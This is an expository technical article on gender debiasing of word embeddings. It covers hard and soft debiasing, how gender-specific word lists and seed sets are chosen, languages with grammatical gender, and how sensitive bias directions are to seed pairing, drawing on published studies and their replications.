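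Subtracting μ_B before rescaling centres the pair. This matters when both words lie on the same side of zero, as "female" and "male" do in the Google News vectors. Without centring, rescaling would turn both components into +g and make the two words identical, which would break analogies such as "father is to male as mother is to female". If the components are 0.3 and 0.1, for example, centring changes them to 0.1 and −0.1, and rescaling then turns them into +g and −g.

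Equalizing never narrows the gender gap within a pair and usually widens it. Let h be half the difference between the two original vectors. Since both vectors have length one, ‖μ‖² + ‖h‖² = 1, and therefore

1 − ‖ν‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖μ_B‖²

The new gender component is therefore at least as long as h, which contains every difference between the two words, including those unrelated to gender. In the example, the gap along g grows from 1 to about 1.07.

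### Why neutral words end up equidistant

Together, the two steps guarantee that every neutralized word is equally far from both words of every equalized pair. Bolukbasi and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) found the equations opaque and wrote out the missing steps in *It's All in the Name*.

Let n be a neutralized word, and let e₁ = ν + p₁ and e₂ = ν + p₂ be the two words of an equalized pair, where p₁ and p₂ lie in the bias subspace.

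1. Both equalized vectors have length one. Since ν is perpendicular to p₁, ‖e₁‖² = ‖ν‖² + ‖p₁‖² = ‖ν‖² + (1 − ‖ν‖²) = 1, and the same holds for e₂.
2. The neutralized word has no component in the bias subspace, so n · p₁ = n · p₂ = 0. It follows that n · e₁ = n · ν = n · e₂.
3. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their inner product. Therefore ‖n − e₁‖² = 2 − 2(n · ν) = ‖n − e₂‖².

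In the example, after debiasing, "babysit" has an inner product of 0.83 with both "grandmother" and "grandfather", and "nurse" has an inner product of 0.15 with both. A word can still be closer to one pair than to another. "Babysit" should also be equally far from "gal" and "guy", but further from them than from "grandmother" and "grandfather".

The guarantee that a neutral word is equally close to both words in a pair covers only the pairs on the list. The 2016 list, which WEFE reproduces, has 52 pairs. It includes "wives" and "husbands" but not "wife" and "husband", so a neutral word can still be closer to "wife" than to "husband".

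### What equalizing destroys

Equalizing removes some useful differences, as Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge. "To grandfather a regulation" means to exempt existing cases from it, so a language model should give that phrase a higher probability than "to grandmother a regulation". After equalizing, "regulation" is equally close to "grandfather" and "grandmother", and the vectors no longer support the distinction.

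Other pairs on the list lose more, including "prostate cancer" and "ovarian cancer", "Catholic priest" and "nun", and "fella" and "granny". Once the method equalizes the last pair, neutral words about old age are no closer to "granny" than to "fella".

Sets of more than two words create further problems. With a single bias direction, the fraction in the formula can only be g or −g, so at least two of any three words become identical. Using a subspace with more than one dimension avoids this, but the choice of words still matters. In WEFE's example for ethnicity, one of the sets to equalize is "doctor", "engineer", "laborer" and "teacher". Under the formula, these occupations would differ only within the ethnicity subspace, although debiasing is meant to remove their differences there.

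Equalizing may not bring enough benefit to justify these losses. Vargas and Cotterell compared the full method with a version that neutralizes every word and equalizes none, and found no consistent gain on WEAT from equalizing. In the Google News vectors, the effect size for career and family was 1.299 with the full method and 1.327 with neutralizing alone. For mathematics and the arts, the full method gave −1.173 and neutralizing alone gave −0.540, which is closer to zero. However, neutralizing every word also removes the gender component of "she" and "he", so this version suits only applications that do not need it. WEFE lets users keep the gender-specific words and switch off equalizing by supplying an empty list of pairs.

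### Soft debiasing

Bolukbasi and colleagues also proposed soft debiasing, which reduces bias while keeping the vectors closer to the originals. It replaces neutralizing and equalizing with one linear transformation T, a 300 by 300 matrix that multiplies every word vector. Let the columns of W be all the word vectors and the columns of N the neutral ones, and let B be the bias direction. Soft debiasing looks for the T that minimizes

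‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

where ‖ ‖² stands for the sum of a matrix's squared entries. WᵀW contains the inner product of every pair of words, so the first term penalizes changes in similarity. The second term penalizes any component that neutral words still have along the transformed bias direction. The parameter λ sets the balance between the two, and Bolukbasi and colleagues used λ = 0.2. Afterwards they rescaled every vector to length one.

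For a vocabulary of 400,000 words, WᵀW has 400,000 rows and columns, too many to handle directly. The researchers solved for TᵀT instead of T and used a matrix decomposition to reduce the calculation to 300 by 300 matrices.

"Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?" states that a large λ makes soft debiasing the same as neutralizing. This is true of the neutral words, but the transformation T also acts on gender-specific words such as "she" and "he". Because the neutral words are numerous enough to span all 300 dimensions, T can bring the second term of the objective to zero for all of them only by erasing the bias direction. The gender-specific words then lose their gender component too.

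The effect of λ = 0.2 also depends on the size of the vocabulary. Suppose that T only multiplies each word's component along g by a factor t, and that every word is neutral. If S is the sum of the squared components, the quantity to minimize is

(1 − t²)² S² + λ t⁴ S

which is smallest when t² = S / (S + λ). For 26,377 random unit vectors in 300 dimensions, S would be about 88. With λ = 0.2, t² would then be about 0.998, so the gender component would hardly change. In the 2016 benchmarks, soft debiasing moved the scores about as much as hard debiasing did. The software therefore probably scaled the two terms in a way that the paper does not mention.

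### Adjusting the strength

A simpler way to limit the change is to subtract only part of the projection. Sugino and Itoh (2025), in *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding*, use the formula

w′ = w − θ w_B

Setting θ = 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and θ = 1 removes its whole gender component. With θ = 0.5, the "nurse" vector from the earlier example would keep a gender component of 0.3. The user chooses θ separately for each group of words, using charts that show the drawbacks of each setting.

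Sugino and Itoh tried this on nouns from a Japanese Wikipedia embedding, grouped into entertainment, science, politics, sports and business. To check whether a word had kept its meaning, they found the original vector nearest to its debiased vector and had a classifier assign the corresponding word to a category. Accuracy was 94.9% before debiasing and 85.5% after full removal, with the largest losses in politics and science. With θ between 0.7 and 0.9, chosen to balance accuracy against the remaining bias, accuracy rose to 93.3%, partly because the debiasing was weaker.

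Partial projection, a method from Dev and Phillips, also limits how much of a direction it removes. In *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings after SCM-based intersectional bias*, Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) compared it with full projection in word2vec, GloVe and Numberbatch, which also draws on a knowledge graph. They removed directions for warmth and competence, two dimensions along which people stereotype social groups, rather than a gender direction. Partial projection preserved words' neighbourhoods better, but full projection sometimes did better on analogies.

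### The 2016 evaluation

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested their method mainly with analogies. Their generator, which looks for pairs of similar words that differ along she − he, gives each pair x and y the score

cos(she − he, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

The limit on distance, equivalent to an angle of at most 60 degrees, keeps the two words close in meaning. Without it, "her" would be the best female counterpart for most words because it is so strongly feminine. The usual analogy arithmetic produced pairs such as "seventh" and "sixth", which are close together but have little to do with gender. The generator returns the pairs with the highest scores and uses each x only once.

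Ten crowd workers rated each pair. They judged 29 of the top 150 pairs (19%) stereotyped before debiasing and 9 (6%) after hard debiasing. The paper says in one place that a pair counted as stereotyped if at least five workers judged it so, but the published ratings produce these counts only with a threshold of six. A threshold of five gives 38 and 13. The number of appropriate pairs stayed about the same, and the generator still matched "ovarian cancer" with "prostate cancer". Soft debiasing was less effective at removing stereotypes.

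Most of the improvement follows from the formulas. After equalizing, she − he points exactly along g. The difference between two neutralized words has no component along g, so the generator gives the pair a score of 0. "Nurse" and "surgeon" therefore cannot appear on the new list, whatever associations they still have. Of the 29 stereotyped pairs on the original list, 24 contained no word from the paper's list of 218 gender-specific words, so debiasing was certain to remove them. All nine stereotyped pairs on the new list contain a gender-specific word. They include "hostess" and "bartender", "ballerina" and "dancer", and "maid" and "housekeeper".

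The same reasoning applies to single analogies. For "he is to doctor as she is to …", the original vectors gave "nurse" and the debiased ones gave "physician". Once all neutral words are at zero along g, adding she − he no longer changes how they rank, so among the neutral words the search returns the one nearest to "doctor", other than "doctor" itself. Even a perfect analogy test would have this limitation, which is separate from other doubts about analogies as evidence of bias.

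Other measures of success have the same problem. In Responsibly's calculation, the average gender component of occupation names falls from 0.073 to about 0.000000002, which is zero apart from rounding error. WEFE's guide uses a version of WEAT that compares how close eight male and eight female words are to words about careers and families. The score falls from 0.463 to 0.047, but seven of the eight pairs are on the list of pairs to equalize, so their contributions cancel exactly, and only "him" and "hers" can still produce a difference. For indirect bias, which the method does not set to zero, Bolukbasi and colleagues gave one example, based on "softball" and "football", and no overall measurement.

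They also checked whether the vectors were still useful, using two sets of word pairs that test whether related words have similar vectors and one set of grammatical analogies. Higher scores are better. The last three rows cover the full embedding of 3 million entries. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues released a hard-debiased version of this embedding.

| Test | Before | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
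|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, first set | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| Similarity, second set | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| Grammatical analogies | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |
| Similarity, first set (full embedding) | 76.1 | 76.5 | 76.9 |
| Similarity, second set (full embedding) | 70.0 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| Grammatical analogies (full embedding) | 71.2 | 71.2 | 71.2 |

These results are not zero or unchanged by construction, but small differences are to be expected. If two neutral words have cosine c and gender components a and b, neutralizing changes their cosine to

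(c − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If two words have a cosine of 0.5 and each has a gender component of 0.073, hard debiasing lowers their cosine to 0.497. Scores on a benchmark made up mostly of such words would barely change.

The tests also do not measure whether gendered words keep the right relations to one another. Hall Maudslay and colleagues checked this with 506 analogies that should survive debiasing, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". They trained word2vec on news text and on Wikipedia, then applied several versions of hard debiasing. Even with the best version, the error rate rose from 9.3% to 27.1% on the news vectors and from 8.7% to 18.8% on the Wikipedia vectors. On the news vectors, agreement with human ratings of word similarity hardly changed, from 0.385 to 0.386 with one direction removed. Hall Maudslay and colleagues concluded that the method seems to remove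 too much gender information, a loss that the similarity scores did not reflect.

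## How the words to be neutralized are chosen

Hard debiasing needs a second list, also made by hand, to decide which words to neutralize. Position along the bias direction g doesn't determine this, because "queen" should keep its gender component and "nurse" should lose it, yet both lie on the female side of g. English has far fewer gender-specific words than neutral ones, so Bolukbasi and colleagues listed the gender-specific words and neutralized everything else.

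### The 218 words and their extension

Bolukbasi et al. looked up each of the 26,377 words in their filtered embedding in WordNet, a dictionary database. They kept a word as a candidate for the gender-specific list if the definition of its most frequent sense contained one of fourteen terms, such as "female", "man", "sister" or "husband". They then checked the hundreds of candidates by hand. They dropped "mating", for example, because its definition mentions a male and a female but the word is not specific to either. When in doubt, they treated a word as neutral, a strict rule chosen with web search in mind. The final list had 218 gender-specific words.

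The list of words that keep their gender includes "she", "uncle" and "queen" but also, surprisingly, "deer", "lion", "viagra" and "feminism". "Lion" is probably there because dictionaries mention the male's mane. The list includes "actress", "waitress" and "heroine" but not "actor", "waiter" and "hero". Unless a later step adds the masculine words, the method removes gender from "actor" and keeps it in "actress", as if the masculine form were the general term.

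To cover all 3 million entries of the Google News embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that fits a flat boundary between two classes of vectors. The 218 words were one class and the rest of the filtered vocabulary was the other. Adding the words the classifier selected to the original 218 gave a list of 6,449, about 0.2% of the embedding.

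This classifier cannot separate gender-specific words from neutral ones using the gender direction g alone. "King" and "queen" lie at opposite ends of g, with neutral words such as "table" between them, so no single cut-off along g puts "king" and "queen" on one side and "table" on the other. The classifier has to use other features that gender-specific words share, and some of these, such as referring to people or families, are not necessarily connected with gender.

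### Why the two accuracy figures differ

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested the classifier by repeatedly training it on nine tenths of the words and testing it on the remaining tenth. They report an F-score of 0.627 and a balanced accuracy of 95%. Ordinary accuracy would be uninformative because a program that labeled every word neutral would be right 99.2% of the time.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of gender-specific words and the share of neutral words that the classifier labels correctly. If both shares were 95%, the classifier would find 207 of the 218 gender-specific words, but it would also wrongly flag 5% of the 26,159 neutral words, or 1,308 words. Only 14% of the words it flagged would be gender-specific.

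The F-score reveals this problem because it combines precision (the share of flagged words that are correct) with recall (the share of gender-specific words that are flagged). In this example it would be only 0.24. The classifier's F-score of 0.627 is higher, but if its precision and recall were equal, it would still miss more than a third of the gender-specific words, and more than a third of the words it flagged would be wrong.

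The two figures also describe different classifiers. The F-score is for the classifier with default settings, which produced the list. For the balanced accuracy, Bolukbasi and colleagues weighted the two classes equally and tuned the classifier separately, so the 95% is weak evidence of the quality of the 6,449 words. Both tests also treat the 218 hand-picked words as correct and cover only the filtered vocabulary, which leaves out the capitalized names, phrases and fragments in the full embedding.

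Other versions of the list differ considerably. The published code, *Debiaswe* on GitHub, comes with 1,441 gender-specific words instead of 6,449. Hall Maudslay and colleagues retrained the classifier on their own embeddings and got 2,141 words for news text and 7,146 for Wikipedia. In a student replication at Carleton College, Varma, Polanco and colleagues got 5,721 words, only 2,712 of them on the original list. They found nonsensical entries on both lists, including "Senate_Permanent_Subcommittee" on the original.

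### The 2019 test and its replacement rule

Ethayarajh and colleagues argued that choosing the right words matters as much as the debiasing itself. They objected that the 2016 evaluation generated new analogies instead of checking what happened to the old ones, so they took appropriate and biased analogies from the 2016 lists and counted how many survived debiasing in a skip-gram embedding of Wikipedia. The 2016 word list was meant to preserve appropriate analogies and remove biased ones, but among strongly gendered analogies, 16.5% of the appropriate ones and 80.0% of the biased ones survived when it was used. They noted that the list wrongly included "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" and omitted "godfather".

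These results are hard to reconcile with the list in the 2016 paper. "Godfather" is one of the 218 original words, and the classifier only adds to them. About two thirds of the analogies that crowd workers had judged appropriate (49) use two of the 218 words, so neutralizing should leave them untouched. Most of the biased analogies contain none of the 218 words and should disappear unless the classifier added their words to the list. A few bad entries cannot explain such a reversal, so Ethayarajh and colleagues may have used a different version of the list or applied it incorrectly.

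Their replacement needs no classifier. It uses two directions, each the first principal component of a set of differences. One, b*, comes from gender-defining pairs such as "man" and "woman". The other, b′, comes from biased analogies, such as "doctor" and "midwife". The rule is to neutralize a word w only if

|w · b*| < |w · b′|

If "queen" had components of 0.8 along b* and 0.5 along b′, it would keep its gender component. If "nurse" had components of 0.4 and 0.7, the method would neutralize it. This rule preserved 94.9% of the strong appropriate analogies, but also 36.7% of the biased ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the rule unsupervised, although people had to label the biased analogies used to define b′. They also do not say whether they tested the rule on those same analogies.

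A later comparison reached a different verdict. Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, assembled 352 gender-specific words and 352 others, mostly occupations, and tried three ways of telling them apart:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 classifier | 97.2% | 59.4% | 78.8% |
| Two-direction rule | 60.6% | 53.4% | 59.4% |
| Dictionary agreement | 89.7% | 81.3% | 85.9% |

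Here the 2016 classifier rarely flagged a word as gender-specific by mistake, but it missed about 40% of the gender-specific words, which hard debiasing would then neutralize. This could help explain why Hall Maudslay and colleagues found that the method removes too much gender information. The two-direction rule did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Some of its errors may be harmless in practice, because the rule can misclassify words that have almost no component along either direction, and these words have little gender information to remove.

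The third method, developed by Kumar and colleagues, exempts a word if more than half of the dictionaries consulted use a gendered term in its definition. They used WordNet and the Oxford dictionary, so both definitions had to include one. Because the method doesn't use the word vectors, it cannot pick up their biases. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the SVM does pick them up, and cite its classification of "blondes" as gender-specific.

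Dictionaries have biases too, however. Bartl and Leavy (2022) point out in *Inferring Gender* that WordNet defines "businessman" as a person engaged in business, so a search of its definitions would classify the word as neutral. They added a rule for endings such as "-man" and "-woman" and took a majority vote of three dictionaries. Their program classified words as masculine, feminine or neutral with 84% accuracy on a sample from Wikipedia and 87% on a list of 134 mostly gendered words.

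### Beards, rabbis and nursing

Even a perfect classifier would need people to decide which words are gendered by definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that their choices are partly subjective and mention "beard", "estrogen" and "rabbi" as words with exceptions, since some women have beards, men have small amounts of estrogen, and Reform Judaism recognizes female rabbis. They still included "beard" and "estrogen" in their list of gendered words, but not "rabbi". They treated clothing as neutral because people of any gender may wear it, even though WordNet defines "vest" as a men's undergarment. Kumar and colleagues instead exempt "bikini", along with "beard", because they consider the meanings of both words closely tied to gender.

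"Nursing" poses a different problem because it has two senses. The profession is gender-neutral, but Bolukbasi and colleagues regard nursing a baby as specific to women. A word embedding gives both senses the same vector, so the result is wrong for one of them whether or not the word is neutralized.

Word meanings also change, and Hall Maudslay and colleagues warn that pairing "manager" with "manageress" perpetuates a male reading of a word that has become neutral. Bartl and Leavy argue that hand-made lists go out of date and often contain their compilers' value judgements. Lists of female and male words also leave out non-binary people.

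A word can be both gendered by definition and stereotyped. "Housewife", "maid" and "handyman" are on the 2016 list, so neutralization leaves their stereotypical associations intact along with their definitional gender.

The 2016 rule treats doubtful words as neutral. This leaves fewer possible stereotypes in the embedding, but it also removes part of the meaning of more words that should have been exempt. That tradeoff may be reasonable for a search engine that ranks job candidates, but less so for a program that has to work out who "she" refers to.

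### First names

The 218 words include no first names because the filtered vocabulary left out capitalized words. Kumar and colleagues keep the gender of all names, but using names can still be unfair. In the hypothetical search that ranks John's page above Mary's, the harm comes from the names. Neutralizing "programmer" makes it equally close to both names only if the method also equalizes them as a pair.

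Names do not come in obvious pairs, and they vary in how strongly they indicate gender. Hall Maudslay and colleagues paired the 2,500 most common male names in American Social Security records with the 2,500 most common female names, matching them by frequency and by how specific each name is to one gender. Matching by frequency alone could pair "Taylor", which many men and women share, with "John", while matching by gender-specificity alone could pair the common "James" with the rare "Sybil".

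The name pairs were designed mainly for swapping names in the training text, but they were also tried as extra pairs to equalize. In a Wikipedia embedding with a two-dimensional bias subspace, equalizing them lowered the WEAT effect size for careers and family from 1.67 to 0.85. In the news embedding, the effect size fell from 1.15 to 0.59. This version of WEAT uses first names to represent gender, so the drop shows that equalizing changed the names' vectors but isn't evidence that it made other words less biased.

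### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish, a list of gender-specific words would have to include every noun, because every noun has a grammatical gender. "Agua" (water) is feminine and "mapa" (map) is masculine, and the articles and adjectives around them agree. A male nurse is "enfermero" and a female nurse "enfermera", so their positions on opposite sides of a gender direction reflect grammar rather than a stereotype. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (McCurdy and Serbetci, 2020) found that grammatical gender has a larger effect on embeddings than topical gender bias does. Reducing words in the training text to their dictionary forms may weaken both effects, but it also discards grammatical information.

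Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, tried to separate the two effects instead. They computed one direction from pairs such as "mujer" (woman) and "hombre" (man). To find a second, grammatical direction d, they took about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns and used linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the direction that best separates two groups. The cosine between the two directions was 0.389, so the first still contained some grammar. They removed it:

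s = g − (g · d) d

The remaining direction, s, represents the gender in a word's meaning. Zhou and colleagues removed the component along s from nouns for objects but kept these nouns' grammatical gender. Occupations with masculine and feminine forms keep a component along s, but the method shifts both forms until they are equally far from a neutral point. Before the shift, the feminine forms of Spanish occupations were farther from that point than the masculine ones.

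The shift reduced their measure of this imbalance from 3.69 to 0.31 in Spanish and from 2.34 to 0.24 in French. A drop was expected, because the method makes the pairs symmetrical. Translation was a more independent test. In vectors shared by English and Spanish, "good is to doctor as buena is to …" should give "doctora". On a scale where 1 means that the right word always comes first, the original vectors scored 0.69 for masculine answers and 0.21 for feminine ones. After Zhou and colleagues also hard-debiased the English vectors, the scores were 0.64 and 0.35, so the gap narrowed from 0.48 to 0.29.

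More recent work applies the idea to language models that compute a new vector for a word in each sentence. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, compared ways of finding the grammatical gender direction from about 6,000 nouns each in Spanish and French. They scored each method by how much grammatical gender it removed from nouns for objects and how much difference it left between male and female occupation words. The difference between the average masculine and feminine vectors gave a combined score of 0.870, against 0.578 for the discriminant analysis that Zhou and colleagues had used. They also conclude that artificial template sentences give a cleaner direction than natural text, but in their unweighted comparisons templates did better in only three of six combinations of language and model.

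### Whether to neutralize every word

One way to avoid choosing is to neutralize the whole vocabulary, including "she" and "he". Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, argue for this using a program that predicts people's occupations from their biographies. For each of 28 occupations, they measured the gap between the shares of women and men in that occupation whom the program classified correctly, then averaged the gaps.

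With the original vectors, the gap was 0.091. Standard hard debiasing, which does not neutralize gender-specific words, increased it to 0.119. Prost and colleagues suggest that neutral words, which make up about 95% of a biography, had small gender components that acted as noise, and that removing these components made the signal from words such as "she" clearer. Neutralizing every word and equalizing the pairs reduced the gap to 0.069, and accuracy barely changed, from 0.818 to 0.817. Neutralizing every word without equalizing gave a gap of 0.103, larger than with the original vectors.

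Equalizing fully neutralized pairs makes the two words of each pair identical. That is acceptable for sorting biographies, which doesn't require information about gender. But a translation program could no longer use the vectors for "she" and "he" to choose between "enfermera" and "enfermero", and Ethayarajh and colleagues object that neutralizing everything can break appropriate analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend adapting the list to the application, but a debiased embedding released for general use has only one list for every application.

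## How much the result depends on the seed words

Neutralizing removes whatever consistently separates the two sides of the seed list, so badly chosen seeds can make it remove the wrong thing. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked their ten pairs against people's judgement, but many researchers have since reused existing lists without such a check. Antoniak and Mimno (*Bad Seeds*, 2021) collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias in text and tested how much the choice of seeds matters. They were measuring bias rather than removing it, but they built their directions in two ways that debiasing also uses: from the principal components of paired seeds, and from the difference between the average vectors of two seed sets.

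### Where seed sets come from

| Source of the seeds | Papers (of 18) | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted from the text under study | 7 | Unintended words slip in |
| Reused from earlier work on bias | 7 | Words differ in frequency or meaning in the new text |
| Borrowed from the social sciences | 6 | Earlier validation may not carry over |
| Chosen by the researchers | 5 | The list reflects their own biases |
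| Adapted from dictionaries and similar resources | 3 | The words may not suit a new subject |
| Suggested or checked by crowd workers | 2 | Popular stereotypes enter the list |
| Taken from population records | 2 | Categories are crude and mostly American |

The counts add up to more than 18 because some papers drew on several sources. The lists were often difficult to trace. Some existed only in code, and Antoniak and Mimno found contradictory sources for more than one project. In one case they could not find the full list.

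Several of the lists contain the stereotypes they are supposed to help detect. Empath, a text-analysis tool whose word lists were checked by crowd workers, has a "domestic work" list that includes "mom", "mum" and "nanny". A researcher using it to test whether a text associates women with housework would partly be comparing women with words for women. Empath's "ugliness" list includes "fat", "wrinkled" and "crippled". The unpleasant words in WEAT include "poverty", "jail" and "cancer", which may be more common in text about some groups than others for reasons unrelated to the writers' attitudes. One set of female seeds contains only occupations, such as "nanny", "secretary" and "nurse". Antoniak and Mimno accept that a study of stereotypes may need such words, but want the choice to be deliberate and documented.

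Problems with seed lists have persisted. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) found lists in which "nurse" counts as a female word, "cow" and "bull" are a gender pair, or only three religions appear. They use a language model to generate new lists, giving it rules to follow and checking its output. They then use these lists to audit the training text of other language models.

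### The corpora and the coherence score

Antoniak and Mimno trained embeddings on four fairly small collections, of the kind a social scientist might want to compare:

- 8,888 *New York Times* articles from April to June 2016 (7 million words)
- 28,472 Wikipedia articles from a collection called WikiText (99 million words)
- reviews of romance novels from the website Goodreads (25 million words)
- Goodreads reviews of history and biography (14 million words)

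They resampled the documents in each collection 20 times and trained a 100-dimensional skip-gram model on each sample to measure how much results varied with the documents sampled. They also repeated some tests on the Google News vectors.

One test measured how close six sets of female seeds from earlier papers came to the average of WEAT's unpleasant words in reviews from two genres. A hypothetical scholar would use this measurement to ask whether reviewers portray women more negatively in one genre than in the other. The genres looked alike with some seed sets and clearly different with others, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on the set used. The comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because one of the six sets is the list of stereotyped occupations, which nobody would expect to behave like "she" and "woman".

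To measure how well a direction separates its own seeds, Antoniak and Mimno defined a coherence score. They rank the whole vocabulary by cosine with the direction, average the ranks of the words in each seed set, and take the gap:

coherence = |R₁ − R₂|

Coherence is the gap between the two average ranks, R₁ and R₂, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In a vocabulary of 1,000 words, average ranks of 50 and 950 would give a coherence of about 0.9.

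Arbitrary seed sets can have high coherence scores. Antoniak and Mimno generated artificial seed sets, each made of a random word and its four nearest neighbours. "Mile, miles, yards, yard, feet" against "example, instance, purposes, explanation, shorthand" scored 1.000 after rounding, although no one would call the contrast between them a bias. The seeds define the direction, so they tend to end up at its extremes. For example, if ten random unit vectors in 100 dimensions were split into two sets of five, each would have a cosine of about 0.32 in absolute value with the difference between the two averages, compared with a typical value of 0.1 for other words. High coherence is therefore weak evidence that the seeds represent a meaningful concept, though low coherence is still a warning.

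Among the published sets, career words against family words scored 0.933 in the Wikipedia text, and a short list of female and male pronouns and family words scored 0.909. A much longer list of female and male words, which includes rare words such as "sororal" and "barwoman", scored only 0.375.

The lowest score, 0.050, was for surnames meant to represent Black and white Americans. The two lists come from *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, and each has 20 names, of which 19 are the same. The only difference is that the Black list has "Howard" and the white list has "Nelson". When one average is subtracted from the other, the 19 shared names cancel out:

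average of Black surnames − average of white surnames = (Howard − Nelson) / 20

A direction meant to represent race would therefore represent the difference between two surnames. The score of 0.050 also follows from the overlap, because even if "Howard" ranks first in the vocabulary and "Nelson" last, the average ranks of the two sets can differ by only a twentieth of the vocabulary. Antoniak and Mimno point out that the earlier paper had already noted that census surnames cannot separate these two groups. Comparing the lists would have revealed the problem without any embedding.

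### Pairing

The principal component method also depends on how the seed words are paired. With the ten gender pairs as originally matched, Antoniak and Mimno found a single dominant component in the *New York Times* vectors, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had in the much larger Google News embedding. When they shuffled the pairings, the dominant component disappeared, although the share of variance explained by successive components still fell faster than for random words.

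Shuffling has this effect because the shuffled pairs differ in more than gender. One of them, "herself" and "man", also differs in part of speech. These other differences vary from pair to pair, so gender accounts for a smaller share of the total. In the shuffled *New York Times* direction, "son", "father", "mother" and "aunt" all lay at the same end, so the direction reflected family more than gender.

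For social class, by contrast, the original pairs, such as "richest" and "poorest" or "expensive" and "inexpensive", gave a weaker first component than the shuffled ones. This may be because four of the eight shuffled pairs matched a word used mainly for people with one used mainly for goods or prices: "luxury" and "poorest", "affluent" and "cheap", "richest" and "inexpensive", "expensive" and "poor". The method squares the differences between paired words, so these four pairs reinforce one another regardless of which side the word for people is on. If so, the stronger component represents the difference between people and goods, and a researcher who picked the pairing that explained the most variance would have ended up with the worse measure of class.

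A dominant component shows that the pairs differ in roughly the same way, but not what that difference is or that it has the same meaning in the rest of the vocabulary. Dev and Phillips's control experiments with mismatched pairs support the same conclusion. The lack of a dominant component also doesn't show that a text contains no bias, because the pairs may be poorly matched.

The words at each end of a direction are more informative. In the *New York Times* vectors, the direction built from properly paired seed words had "herself", "ms", "her", "she" and "pregnant" at the female end, and "his", "himself", "syndergaard", "baseball" and "pitching" at the male end. Noah Syndergaard was a pitcher for the New York Mets, and the articles came from the first months of a baseball season. The direction is clearly about gender, but neutralizing words along it would also remove a little information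 about baseball.

Some seeds have no natural partner. Shuffling the pairs made no significant difference for lists of names, but it did for pleasant and unpleasant words and for words about Christianity and Islam. A 2026 debiasing study by Kocadag and colleagues still used random pairing. They had more than 1,600 compound vectors, each representing a combination of gender and race. Matching these by hand would have taken too long, so they shuffled the list and paired each vector with another. They ran every configuration three times to reduce the effect of chance, but did not check whether the pairs made sense. Repeated runs can average out the effect of any one shuffle, but they don't help if the pairs lack a shared contrast.

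### Similar seed sets and the reproduction

Seeds also work less well if the two sets are close in meaning. Antoniak and Mimno measured the similarity of two sets by the cosine between their average vectors. Across artificial sets of nouns from the Wikipedia text, this similarity correlated at −0.67 with the share of variance that the first component explained. If the two averages nearly coincide, the sets have little consistent difference between them, and most of the variation comes from the peculiarities of individual words.

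To represent race, one comparison used first names, such as "Jamal" and "Lakisha" against "Brad" and "Emily". The two sets were similar and gave a weak first component. Another comparison used stereotyped roles, with "slave", "criminal" and "runner" against "manager", "executive" and "farmer", and gave a stronger one. Explained variance therefore cannot be the only criterion for choosing seeds, because the stereotyped sets score higher on it.

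In *[Re] Badder Seeds*, Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022) repeated Antoniak and Mimno's whole study. They wrote all the code themselves because the original pair had published their seed sets but not their programs. They confirmed most of the results, including the counts of where seeds came from, which they checked by reading all 18 papers. As in the original study, shuffling the gender pairs weakened the first component, some other sets did better when shuffled, and the closeness of "female" to "unpleasant" varied widely with the seed list.

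The link between similarity and explained variance held up less well. It appeared in the Wikipedia and *New York Times* vectors, but was almost absent or slightly positive in the two Goodreads collections. Antoniak and Mimno had plotted it only for Wikipedia, but reported similar trends in their other collections. Similar sets did have lower coherence in all four collections, which is less surprising given how the score works. Van der Togt and colleagues also could not reproduce the vocabulary sizes. They counted 228,318 distinct words in the Wikipedia text, which is much closer to the collection's official statistics than the original paper's 546,828. The original paper and emails from Antoniak and Mimno gave inconsistent cut-offs for rare words, so the reproduction used three. These discrepancies make the exact figures less certain, but do not affect the main finding that seed sets for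 the same concept can give different results.

### Part of speech

Antoniak and Mimno kept part of speech constant in their artificial sets, so they didn't test its effect. The clearest evidence of that effect comes from *The Role of Protected Class Word Lists in Bias Identification* (Sedoc and Ungar, 2019), which used ELMo and BERT, two language models that compute a new vector for a word each time it occurs. A single pair such as "man" and "woman" therefore yields hundreds of vectors, enough to run PCA on that pair alone and see what it captures.

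The vectors for "man" and "woman" separated cleanly along the first component. When Sedoc and Ungar added "Mary" and "John", the first component instead separated names from other words. When they added "boy" and "girl" to "man" and "woman", the first component separated adults from children, with "boy" and "girl" at almost the same position. Removing that direction would have removed the age difference and left most of the gender difference.

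The 2016 procedure subtracts each pair's average before running PCA, but Sedoc and Ungar pooled all the vectors without doing this. Subtracting the averages would have removed most of the difference between adults and children. Their result is therefore a strong argument against applying PCA to one unpaired list, but a weaker one against the 2016 procedure.

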